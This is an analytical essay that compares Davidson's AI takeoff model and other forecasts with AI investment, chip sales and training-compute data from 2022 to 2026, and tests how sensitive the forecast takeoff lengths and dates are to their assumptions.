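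| GATE with uncertainty | The best plan given the planner's beliefs | When AI passes a level that the planner thought might be the maximum | The same, plus doubt about whether AI can go further |
| Wachter and Wachter | Company spending and plans to 2027, then assumed chances of further booms | Each boom acts as one | Firms stop expanding when they have the equipment that current productivity justifies |
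| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | The fastest path that today's industries allow | None, because it starts at full automation | Capacity to build machinery, factories and power plants |

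## How the assumptions compare with AI spending since 2022

Davidson based his growth rates on data that mostly ended between 2020 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI spending has since grown much faster than he expected before recognition, and by most measures faster than he expected after it. However, his rates cover chips of every kind and exclude price rises, while most published figures are in dollars and cover only AI.

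### Company investment and chip sales

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the building. Wachter and Wachter collected their capex from company accounts, with forecasts for 2026 and their own estimate for 2027. The growth rates here are continuous, like all those below unless marked otherwise:

| Year | Capex of the five firms ($ billion) | Growth | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
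| 2022 | 155 | | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 226 | 41% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 52% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 68% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 37% | 3.4% |

The boom began in 2023 despite that year's fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year. The five firms probably paid for many of those chips by buying less of other equipment, which they could do only temporarily.

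The 68% for 2026 is somewhat too high, because Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the twelve months to June 2025 and its 2026 figure comes from analysts using a different basis. Without Microsoft, growth is 61%. The Financial Times put the combined 2025 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the same four expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, a continuous growth rate of about 58%. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, or 61% as a continuous rate.

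Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to its retail business. A large share also goes to data-centre buildings, which made up about 35% of Google's technical investment that quarter. The rest went to servers and networking equipment.

Chip sales measure AI hardware more directly. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier (a continuous rate of 71%). Its data-centre revenue rose 110% (a continuous rate of 74%) to $107.6 billion. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* put the whole AI chip market at about $20 billion and cited extrapolations in which it grew 15-fold, to $300 billion, by 2030. At its pace in the October quarter, Nvidia alone would sell $430 billion of data-centre products in a year, passing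 the $300 billion level about four years early.

The five firms' capex may now understate growth in demand. They owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but other buyers are expanding faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest quarterly sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% from a year earlier, while sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose 195%.

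### More chips, better chips or higher prices

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100 processors, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. New sales are now growing somewhat more slowly than this stock. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a continuous rate of 92% a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

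Part of the 92% comes from better chips. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, a continuous rate of 26%. Subtracting that leaves 66% for growth in the amount of hardware, which is the quantity Davidson forecasts. The split was similar in Broadcom's recent shipments to Google of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that these shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The increase in the number of chips therefore accounted for about 72% of the growth in computing power in logarithmic terms, the same proportion as 66 out of 92.

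Nvidia's accounts suggest that higher profit margins explain little of its revenue growth. Its gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026. Production costs therefore grew about 65%, close to the 66% estimate for hardware. The match is partly coincidental, because a sharp rise in memory prices also pushed up Nvidia's costs.

Developers that rent chips have seen larger price rises. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of renting a processor rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025. If it paid the higher price for everything, it would get 2.3 times as many processor-hours as in 2025. Long contracts at older prices would bring that figure closer to three.

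The 66% is still not comparable with Davidson's 22% for all chips, because it includes displacement of other products. TSMC's production costs are a rough guide to the world's output of advanced chips, and they grew about 20% a year in 2025 and 2026. If output grew at the same rate, the growth in AI computing capacity divides as follows:

| Source of growth in new AI computing capacity | Contribution to the annual rate |
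|---|---|
| Better chips for the same money | 26 percentage points |
| Growth in all advanced chip production | 20 percentage points |
| AI's rising share of that production | 46 percentage points |
| Total | 92 percentage points |

Davidson's estimate of chip production has therefore held up well. His forecast for AI computing was far too low because he left out displacement, which contributed more than twice as much as new production. He expected the amount of AI hardware in use to grow fivefold between 2022 and 2030. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and after allowing for better chips, that is a 16-fold increase in hardware in three years. (His starting point included graphics processors for gaming, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to him.)

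### The largest training runs

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so the best evidence of spending is the amount of computation used. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a continuously compounded rate of 161%. The largest training run in that summary used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

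Grok 4 took about 170 times as much computation as the largest public run of 2022. If that run cost $10 million, Davidson's starting point, and the price of computation fell at its usual pace over the next three and a quarter years, Grok 4 cost roughly $700 million at rental prices. Davidson's path from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030 reaches only $114 million by then, and $700 million at the end of 2027. By this estimate, spending on the largest run was about two and a half years ahead of his forecast. It had grown 131% a year, compared with the 75% he assumes before recognition and 97% after.

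At that pace, the largest run would reach $4 billion in late 2026. No published estimate confirms that a run has reached that size, because Epoch AI has little data on the leading developers' runs after early 2025. But those developers could probably afford one. A $4 billion run would take 8% of the computing budget OpenAI planned for 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Davidson thought that AI companies could buy computation for about a third of the rental price, so his $4 billion run might cost its developer closer to $1 billion.

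Growth in the largest run's share of world capacity is harder to measure. Subtracting the 119% growth in AI computing capacity from the 161% growth in training computation leaves 42% a year. Comparing the shares directly gives a higher rate, about 75% a year. The largest run of 2022 used about 0.015% of world capacity, based on Lohn's estimate of that capacity, while Grok 4 used between 0.1% and 0.2% of what the world's AI chips could compute in a year, a roughly tenfold increase in share. The subtraction is more reliable because Lohn's estimate is very uncertain. Davidson expected the share to grow about 55% a year before recognition and 75% after it.

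On either calculation, the share could still grow 50- to 100-fold before it reached his limit of 10%. Reaching it would be difficult, though, because the world's AI chips are divided among many developers. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the working chips at the end of 2025, so a run at the limit would have needed all of its chips for eight to twelve months. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the total. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and expand a third faster than the world as a whole. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five, which would make it much easier for a single developer to reach the limit.

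Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. If that site alone ran at 40% of its theoretical speed for four months, it could train a model with about six times the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Research spending

There is much less evidence on research spending. Nvidia's operating expenses rose 57% in the year to October 2026, or 45% as a continuous rate, but they cover sales and administration as well as research. Research spending across the whole industry may be growing much more slowly.

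For software, Davidson guessed that about 20,000 good researchers were working on AI, by multiplying the staff of Google's laboratory DeepMind by 20. No recent count uses the same definition. Budgets are a poor substitute for a headcount because computing makes up most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI. If the chips researchers use for experiments count as research input, that input may have grown about as fast as the companies' computing bills, by 110–139% a year. If only people count, the rate is lower, but nobody has published enough data to say whether it is closer to 20% or 60%.

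AI now does part of the research. By October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. Davidson's 25% covers only human research, so it excludes this growth.

The table sets the measured rates beside Davidson's closest assumptions. For computing capacity and training computation, his rates include improvements in chips.

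| Quantity | Measured growth | Period | Assumed before recognition | Assumed after recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of four large technology firms | 58% | 2025–26 | 20% | 22% |
| Nvidia revenue | 71% | Year to October 2026 | 20% | 22% |
| Amount of new AI hardware | 66% | Since 2024 | 20% | 22% |
| All advanced chip production | About 20% | 2025–26 | Not stated | 22% |
| New AI computing capacity | 92% | Since 2024 | 43% | 48% at first |
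| Spending on the largest run | 131% | 2022–25 | 75% until 2030 | 97% at first |
| Computation in the largest run | 161% | Since 2020 | 98% until 2030 | 123% at first |
| Largest run's share of capacity | About 42% | Since the early 2020s | 55% until 2030 | 75% |
| Hardware research (Nvidia's operating expenses) | 45% | Year to October 2026 | 4–5% | 17% |
| Software research | No comparable figure | | 20% | 25% |

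### Has recognition already happened?

Large technology companies now fit Davidson's description of actors who have recognised AI's value and are investing as fast as they can. This investment is stretching their finances. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for the four firms in Fitzgerald's count, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that those four firms and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

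Technology companies have also committed to purchases years ahead. Google has promised $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its capex for 2026. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, mainly because it signed long contracts for memory. Shortages are holding back some spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. Rising rental prices for processors also suggest that demand exceeds supply.

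The scale of spending supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product (GWP). In Davidson's data, AI chip sales were about 0.024% of GWP, although that figure leaves out buildings and other equipment. As a share of US GDP, AI investment has already passed the telecoms boom's peak of about 1.5%. Davidson expected investment to accelerate until it reached trillions of dollars a year, and spending is now fairly close to that level.

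Investors are less convinced. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares had a record fall, losing nearly $500 billion in market value, after the company kept its capex plan and reported slower advertising growth. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) also reports that Meta's shares fell 10% after it promised to spend more on AI. People who expected AI to take over most cognitive work would presumably welcome more investment in it, but they might still doubt that Alphabet or Meta would be the company to profit. The falling share prices are therefore only weak evidence that investors don't expect AI to have that effect.

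The gap between revenue and investment is another reason for doubt. Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing AI companies, was reportedly approaching annual revenue of $45 billion in May 2026, about 6% of what the four technology firms planned to invest that year. This comparison overstates the gap because the equipment will be used for several years. If all four firms split their spending between servers and buildings as Google does, and servers lasted six years and buildings twenty, the 2026 investment would cost about $90 billion a year. If servers lasted only two years, as Davidson assumes chips do, the cost would be about $250 billion a year. AI services would have to earn much more to cover that, and each further year of investment adds to the annual cost. But revenue is growing quickly. Google's cloud sales more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and Microsoft's grew 48%.

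Davidson's list of major actors also included governments, whose response has been uneven. The United States bans sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, so it clearly considers the chips strategically important, but private companies have paid for nearly all of the investment described here. China doesn't appear to be matching the largest American sites. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Neither country has spent close to the share of national income on AI that governments spent on the Second World War.

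Chipmakers have expanded more slowly than their customers. TSMC's capital spending grew about 10% a year between its plan for 2022 and its budget for 2026, compared with 35% a year in the four years before that. Total production of advanced chips is growing at about the rate Davidson expected after recognition, but it hasn't accelerated much. A surge in factory building would be the clearest sign that companies throughout the supply chain shared the technology companies' expectations.

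It is unclear whether AI has met the FTM's formal trigger for recognition, the automation of 6% of cognitive tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, but AI could automate 6% of the world's cognitive tasks without being able to do a researcher's job. The FTM's compute requirements give a rough date. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4 used about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, and at the present pace the largest training run would reach the requirement for 5% automation in late 2026. With Davidson's much slower rate of algorithmic progress, it would do so in late 2029. Both dates are well before 2034, the year of recognition in his central forecast.

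The evidence is consistent with different actors recognizing AI's potential at different times. The heads of large technology companies and AI developers already behave much as Davidson predicted, but governments and chipmakers only partly do. Both could spend more, though how much more computing power that would buy depends on how many chips factories can make.

If nobody else changes course, growth in AI computing should eventually slow. AI chips' share of advanced logic production is growing 46% a year. At that rate, they would take up all of it by around 2030, though shortages of memory or power could end the shift sooner. After that, growth in new AI computing capacity would come only from better chips and new production, and would be about 46% a year, half its present rate. In this case, applying the FTM's acceleration to today's spending would count the same surge twice.

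Forecasts for 2027 suggest slower growth in dollar spending. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend $1 trillion, up about 31%. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for five firms implies growth of 37%. According to LaC News24, Bank of America expects $1,163 billion, which would be growth of 43% if the figure covers the same five firms. All three rates are well below the 58% for 2026 but above the 22% Davidson assumes after recognition.

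If governments and chipmakers have yet to respond fully, a second surge could follow. Davidson's jump to 22% growth could not describe it, because spending already grows much faster, so a forecaster would need new rates. If the response doubled growth in advanced chip production from 20% to 40%, the top of his plausible range, new AI computing capacity would grow 112% a year while AI chips kept displacing other chips, and 66% a year once they could displace no more.

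But factories ordered in 2027 would not open until 2029 or 2030. Until then, extra money would mostly raise prices or speed up displacement, and the supply of AI computing would grow at a similar rate whether or not a second surge had begun. The difference would appear around 2030, when new capacity would grow either 46% or 66% a year.

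## How much forecasts move when the growth rates change

The amount of AI hardware sold each year has recently grown three times as fast as Davidson assumed chip output would grow after recognition. Tripling the assumed rate in a forecast would not make takeoff three times as fast, because chip output is only one of four quantities that raise the effective compute in the largest training run. A simplified calculation using Davidson's central rates shows how much each quantity matters. It leaves out AI's own contribution to research, so it is not a result from the FTM.

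Suppose the gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude. Chip output grows 22% a year, FLOP per dollar 25% and algorithmic efficiency 31%. Developers can also raise the largest run's share of world capacity tenfold, at 75% a year. The crossing time follows in three steps:

1. The rising share supplies one of the four orders of magnitude, and takes 3.1 years to do so.
2. The other three have to come from chips, FLOP per dollar and algorithms, which together grow 78% a year.
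3. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, and dividing that by 0.78 gives 8.9 years.

Effective compute grows 153% a year while the share is rising, so the first 3.1 years cover about two orders of magnitude. Growth then drops to 78% a year, and the remaining two orders of magnitude take 5.8 years. Davidson's version of this calculation, which uses rounder numbers and appears in the summary Open Philanthropy published, gives about eight years.

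Changing one assumption at a time gives these crossing times:

| Change | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| Chip output grows 10% | 10.5 |
| Chip output grows 40% | 7.2 |
| The largest run's share can rise 100-fold | 6.0 |
| The gap is two orders of magnitude | 3.0 |
| The gap is six orders of magnitude | 14.8 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 110% | 4.4 |

Near the central rate, an extra percentage point of growth in chip output shortens the forecast time by about six weeks. Varying the growth rate across the range Davidson considers plausible, 10% to 40%, changes the forecast by 3.3 years. Widening the gap by one order of magnitude adds almost as much, about three years, and his estimates of the gap range from one to eight orders of magnitude.

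The central result does not depend on how fast developers concentrate chips in one run. Whether the share of chips in that run grows 55% or 450% a year, it contributes the same one order of magnitude well before the crossing ends. The growth rate matters when the gap is small and the share has a lot of room to rise. If the gap is two orders of magnitude and the share can rise 100-fold, the crossing takes three years at 75% growth and less than 11 months at 450%.

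The last row uses the recent pace of algorithmic progress, which is more than three times what Davidson assumed. That pace halves the crossing time and makes the chip assumption less important. Raising growth in chip output from 10% to 40% then shortens the crossing only from 4.8 years to 3.9.

### What each precedent would imply

Davidson's 22% for chip output is the average of three midpoints, so changing one of them moves the result by only a third as much. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a raw munitions range of 20–45%, which has a midpoint of 32.5%. Using that instead of his adjusted 25% raises the average to about 24% and shortens the forecast by about three months. Even the US wartime rate of 80%, which he treats as an exception, would raise the average only to 40%.

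A forecaster who relied on a single precedent would get a much wider spread. These results keep everything else in the example fixed:

| Basis for growth in chip output | Growth rate | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory construction time alone | 17.5% | 9.4 |
| TSMC's production costs, 2025–26 | 20% | 9.1 |
| Davidson's average | 22% | 8.9 |
| Davidson's average with the raw munitions range | 24% | 8.6 |
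| US manufacturing, if all its output went into expansion | 35% | 7.6 |
| Davidson's average with the US munitions rate | 40% | 7.2 |
| British railway investment, 1843–47, after price rises | 50% | 6.5 |
| AI hardware sold since 2024 | 66% | 5.7 |
| US munitions alone | 80% | 5.1 |

The fastest precedents in the table were shorter than the crossing times they imply. US munitions output rose 28-fold in four years, but growth had slowed to 10% by the fourth year. If chip output followed the same path and then stayed level, the crossing would take 6.4 years instead of 5.1.

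The forecast based on the railway boom changes even more when the bust is included. British railway investment in 1850 was 2.7 times its 1843 level, and it was slightly lower in 1860. If chip output followed that path for seven years and then stayed level, the crossing would take about 10.5 years, the same as with Davidson's lowest plausible growth rate. Using the full cycle instead of the upswing therefore adds four years, a bigger difference than switching between most of the precedents makes.

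AI hardware also can't keep growing at its recent rate indefinitely, because much of that growth comes from displacing other chips. If a crossing began in 2027, and AI hardware grew 66% a year until 2030 and then 20% a year as the displacement ended, the crossing would take 7.3 years. That is closer to the result for Davidson's 22% than the current growth rate would suggest.

### When several rates move together

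The example holds growth in FLOP per dollar at 25%, although Davidson expects faster research to raise it gradually. If research spending grows 17% a year and research returns match his estimate, this acceleration shortens the time to the crossing from 8.9 years to 7.5. The next table starts from the 7.5-year version and varies each input across Davidson's plausible range. It assumes that faster software research improves algorithms immediately, which slightly overstates the effect of that research.

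| Input | Low rate | Central rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output (10%, 22%, 40%) | 8.4 years | 7.5 years | 6.4 years |
| Hardware research (8%, 17%, 35%) | 8.4 years | 7.5 years | 6.0 years |
| Software research (15%, 25%, 40%) | 8.4 years | 7.5 years | 6.3 years |
| All three together | 11.7 years | 7.5 years | 4.8 years |

Each input changes the result by two years or a little more. Hardware research matters about as much as chip output in this example, despite its long delay, because the crossing lasts long enough for the new research to accumulate. Hardware research would matter much less in a three-year takeoff.

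Davidson expects the three rates to be high or low together. If they were independent, a high value for one would often offset a low value for another, and results near the 4.8 or 11.7 years in the last row would be rare. Such results are much more likely if the same surge of money and political support drives all three rates.

The size of the gap affects the forecast more than investment does. With all growth rates at their central values, a gap of one order of magnitude takes 1.5 years to cross and a gap of eight takes 15.3, a range of nearly 14 years. Varying all three investment rates together produces a range of about seven years.

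### How AI automation overtakes human investment

The FTM adds a feedback loop to this arithmetic. A larger training run produces AI that can do more research tasks, the research improves chips and algorithms, and those improvements make the next run larger. With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff in the FTM lasts about 12 years if people do all the research and about five if AI helps, and he puts the speed-up from automation at roughly 2.5 times.

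His software equation shows how the loop reduces the importance of human investment. In its simplest form, research input is L^(1−f) × C^f, where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and f is the share of tasks that AI does. When f is constant, the growth rates combine as a weighted average:

g(research input) = (1 − f) × g(human researchers) + f × g(AI researchers)

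Davidson uses 100% a year as a round figure for growth in effective compute. The table applies it to AI researchers and shows growth in total research input for three rates of human investment:

| Tasks AI does | Human research grows 15% | Human research grows 25% | Human research grows 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| 25% | 36% | 44% | 55% |
| 50% | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| 75% | 79% | 81% | 85% |
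| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the lowest and highest rates of human investment falls from 25 percentage points before automation to six by the time AI does three quarters of the tasks.

Davidson estimates when AI's contribution becomes larger than the growth he expects from human investment:

- In software research, AI contributes f × 100%, which reaches the expected 25% growth when AI does 25% of the tasks.
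- In hardware research, he assumes that laboratory equipment accounts for 30% of the work and that AI can't replace it. AI contributes 0.7 × f × 100%, which reaches the expected 17% at almost the same point.
- In chip production, AI contributes by making the whole economy grow faster. Since he assigns half of the world's output to physical capital, AI contributes 0.5 × f × 100%, which reaches the expected 22% when AI does about 45% of tasks.

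These thresholds come from a version of the model without bottlenecks. In a fuller version, the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from the tasks it can do, so AI needs to do more tasks to have the same effect. Davidson suggests the software threshold might really be around 35%.

The share of tasks AI must do before it contributes more than human investment also depends on the growth rates. For chip production, this threshold is 80% if human investment makes output grow 40% a year, and 20% if output grows 10%. Faster growth in effective compute lowers all the thresholds. At the recent pace of about 10.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of 237%, AI would overtake human investment at about 10% of tasks in research and about 19% in chip production. Both are below the 20% at which takeoff begins, so human investment would mainly determine how soon takeoff starts.

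On Davidson's original figures, human investment remains the main influence for part of the takeoff. In the FTM's scale of compute requirements, AI can do 45% of tasks when it is roughly a third of the way across the gap, so growth in chip production has its largest effect in the first third. The research growth rates are the main influence only until shortly after takeoff begins.

Median results from the FTM show how fast progress becomes near the end. They give the time each quantity takes to double:

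| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Ten years before full automation, hardware and software improve at about the pace that human research alone could sustain. In the last year before full automation, FLOP per dollar doubles in less than four months. No plausible increase in research budgets would produce that pace, so the growth rates after recognition have little influence on that final year. Davidson thinks the figures for world output are too high because the model deploys each new AI system immediately.

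He also made one assumption that understates AI's effect on chip production. If AI raises world economic growth from 3% to 7%, the FTM adds the same four percentage points to growth in spending on chips. In practice, firms would probably use AI to build more chip factories and get more out of existing ones. Automation would then overtake human investment in chip production sooner, and the 22% would matter even less.

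### What the simulations found

Davidson's best guesses give a five-year takeoff, but the median he published is about three years. That median comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which he ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. Each input was equally likely to fall between his conservative estimate and his best guess or between his best guess and his aggressive estimate.

Two features of the analysis account for most of the difference. First, he rejected combinations of values in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research, and drew new ones. This removed cases with a wide gap and a low requirement for full automation, which lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Second, he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, which shortened the median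 by another year.

He also ran the analysis with a much lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation, a median of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The takeoff figures include only simulations that reach full automation before 2100:

| Percentile | Full automation, standard requirement | Takeoff length | Full automation, lower requirement | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 years | 2027.0 | 0.5 years |
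| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 years | 2028.6 | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 years | 2033.7 | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 years | 2044.1 | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054.9 | 6.1 years |

In the standard version, the 90th percentile for takeoff is 16 times the 10th. But varying all three investment rates across their plausible ranges in the simplified calculation changed the crossing time by a factor of only 2.4.

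Davidson then varied one input at a time and ranked the seven that affect takeoff length most:

1. The compute needed for full automation.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much less progress researchers make when more of them work in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
6. How much the remaining human tasks hold back research.
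7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer.

No investment growth rate appears on the list. This supports the simplified calculation, in which the gap mattered about twice as much as all the investment rates combined. The ranking also suggests that forecasters can learn more from studying research productivity than budget growth, since the third and fourth inputs both concern how much progress a given amount of research produces.

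An input can rank highly simply because Davidson gave it a wide range, and his ranges for investment may be too narrow, as the recent growth in AI hardware suggests. Testing one input at a time also understates the importance of investment, because it varies correlated growth rates separately. A single input for society's general willingness to invest in AI might have made the list.

The Monte Carlo analysis includes correlations, the strongest of which is between the growth rates for different kinds of AI investment. Davidson also expected a low requirement for full automation to go with a small gap, and with faster investment growth because spending would start from a lower base. In such a simulation, AI crosses the gap quickly while developers can still greatly enlarge the largest training run. This combination, together with AI that already does much of the research, produces most of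 the takeoffs that take under a year.

Correlated inputs make both very short and very long takeoffs more common. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate the extremes. But his method also keeps every input between his conservative and aggressive estimates, which has the opposite effect. He doesn't say which error is larger.

His own forecast has the same three-year median as the simulation but a wider range, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 20. The shorter takeoffs allow for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and the longer ones allow for delays that the FTM leaves out, such as collecting data, introducing AI into research teams and moving people to new work. He made both adjustments without changing the investment rates.

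### Arrival date and takeoff length

An assumption can change the date of full automation without changing how long takeoff lasts. The clearest case is how fast spending grows before recognition. If faster growth brings AI to every level of capability two years earlier, takeoff both begins and ends two years earlier.

Growth after recognition can affect both, because Davidson's trigger comes before takeoff begins. The simplified calculation can start at that trigger, when AI automates 6% of cognitive tasks. Under the FTM's compute requirements, this is about 1.3 orders of magnitude below the start of takeoff. The results again leave out AI's help with research and hold growth in FLOP per dollar at 25%. Because of rounding, some totals differ by 0.1 from the sum of the two periods.

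| Assumption after recognition | Years until takeoff begins | Length of takeoff (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central rates | 2.0 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| Chip output grows 10% | 2.1 | 12.9 | 15.1 |
| Chip output grows 40% | 1.8 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Largest run's share grows 450% until it has risen tenfold | 0.9 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| Largest run's share can rise 100-fold | 2.0 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

Takeoff lasts 10.8 years here, compared with 8.9 in the first example, because developers use up about two thirds of the tenfold rise in share before takeoff begins. The simplified calculation is now closer to the 12 years that the FTM gives without automation.

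Faster growth in chip output shortens takeoff and brings full automation forward by similar amounts. A faster rise in the largest run's share of chips brings the start of takeoff forward by a year but leaves the date of full automation unchanged, so takeoff becomes a year longer. It would shorten takeoff only if most of the rise came after AI reached 20% automation.

A wider effective FLOP gap also makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner. Suppose full automation needs 10^36 FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, and with a gap of six it can do them at 10^30. Full automation comes sooner with the wider gap because AI starts to help with research at a much lower level of compute. Davidson warns that his "aggressive" values, which produce a fast takeoff, can therefore delay full automation.

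Davidson writes that if he had not halved his estimate of the returns to software research, his model would put full automation about three years earlier and also make takeoff faster.

He compares the FTM's dates with those from Cotra's spending schedule, using the same basic estimates of the compute required:

| Requirement for full automation (FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Year on Cotra's schedule | Year in the FTM |
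|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| About 10^36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| About 10^39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Cotra forecast transformative AI, which Davidson considers a lower bar than full automation, so the difference between the models is larger than the dates suggest. Davidson estimates that AI's help with research and economic growth brings the date forward by about six years, and that faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run brings it forward by about two. Other features of the FTM push the date back.

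Those two years are the best available estimate of how much the surge in training budgets changes the arrival date in the FTM. The estimate excludes the effect of faster growth in research spending and is measured against Cotra's schedule, in which spending already grows. The effect would be much larger if measured against a schedule with no growth in spending.

Another assumption, about how much computation people use when running AI, changes the date by more than twice as much. A developer can often improve a model's answers by using more computation on each problem, for instance by generating 100 solutions and choosing the best. In one OpenAI test, this improved results on mathematics problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this effect in the FTM brings full automation forward by about five years, which probably explains why Davidson's other summaries put it around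 2040, whereas this comparison gives 2044.

### How GATE responds to its assumptions

GATE has no investment growth rate to vary, because its planner chooses how much to spend. The nearest equivalent is the exponent in its adjustment-cost formula, which Erdil and colleagues set at 4, with a plausible range of 3 to 5.

Suppose the planner spends ten times what it would cost to buy the entire existing stock at normal prices. The formula then gives these results, with net growth allowing for worn-out chips:

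| Exponent | Capacity added in a year | Net growth, as a continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 147% | 77% |
| 4 | 100% | 53% |
| 5 | 76% | 38% |

Moving from one end of the plausible range to the other halves the growth rate. Doubling the budget has a smaller effect, raising growth from 53% to 68% with the default exponent. For a forecaster using GATE, knowing how fast industry can expand is therefore at least as important as knowing how much investors will spend.

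The same formula limits the effect of investors' doubts, because much of the money they hold back would have been spent on the cost of rapid expansion. When Potlogea and Ho made the planner unsure that full automation was possible, first-year investment fell by more than a third. If the budget in this example fell by the same proportion, growth in capacity would drop from 53% to about 43%.

Tests of the full GATE model need more care than tests of the FTM, because the failed searches Epoch AI warns about could look like large changes in the forecast.
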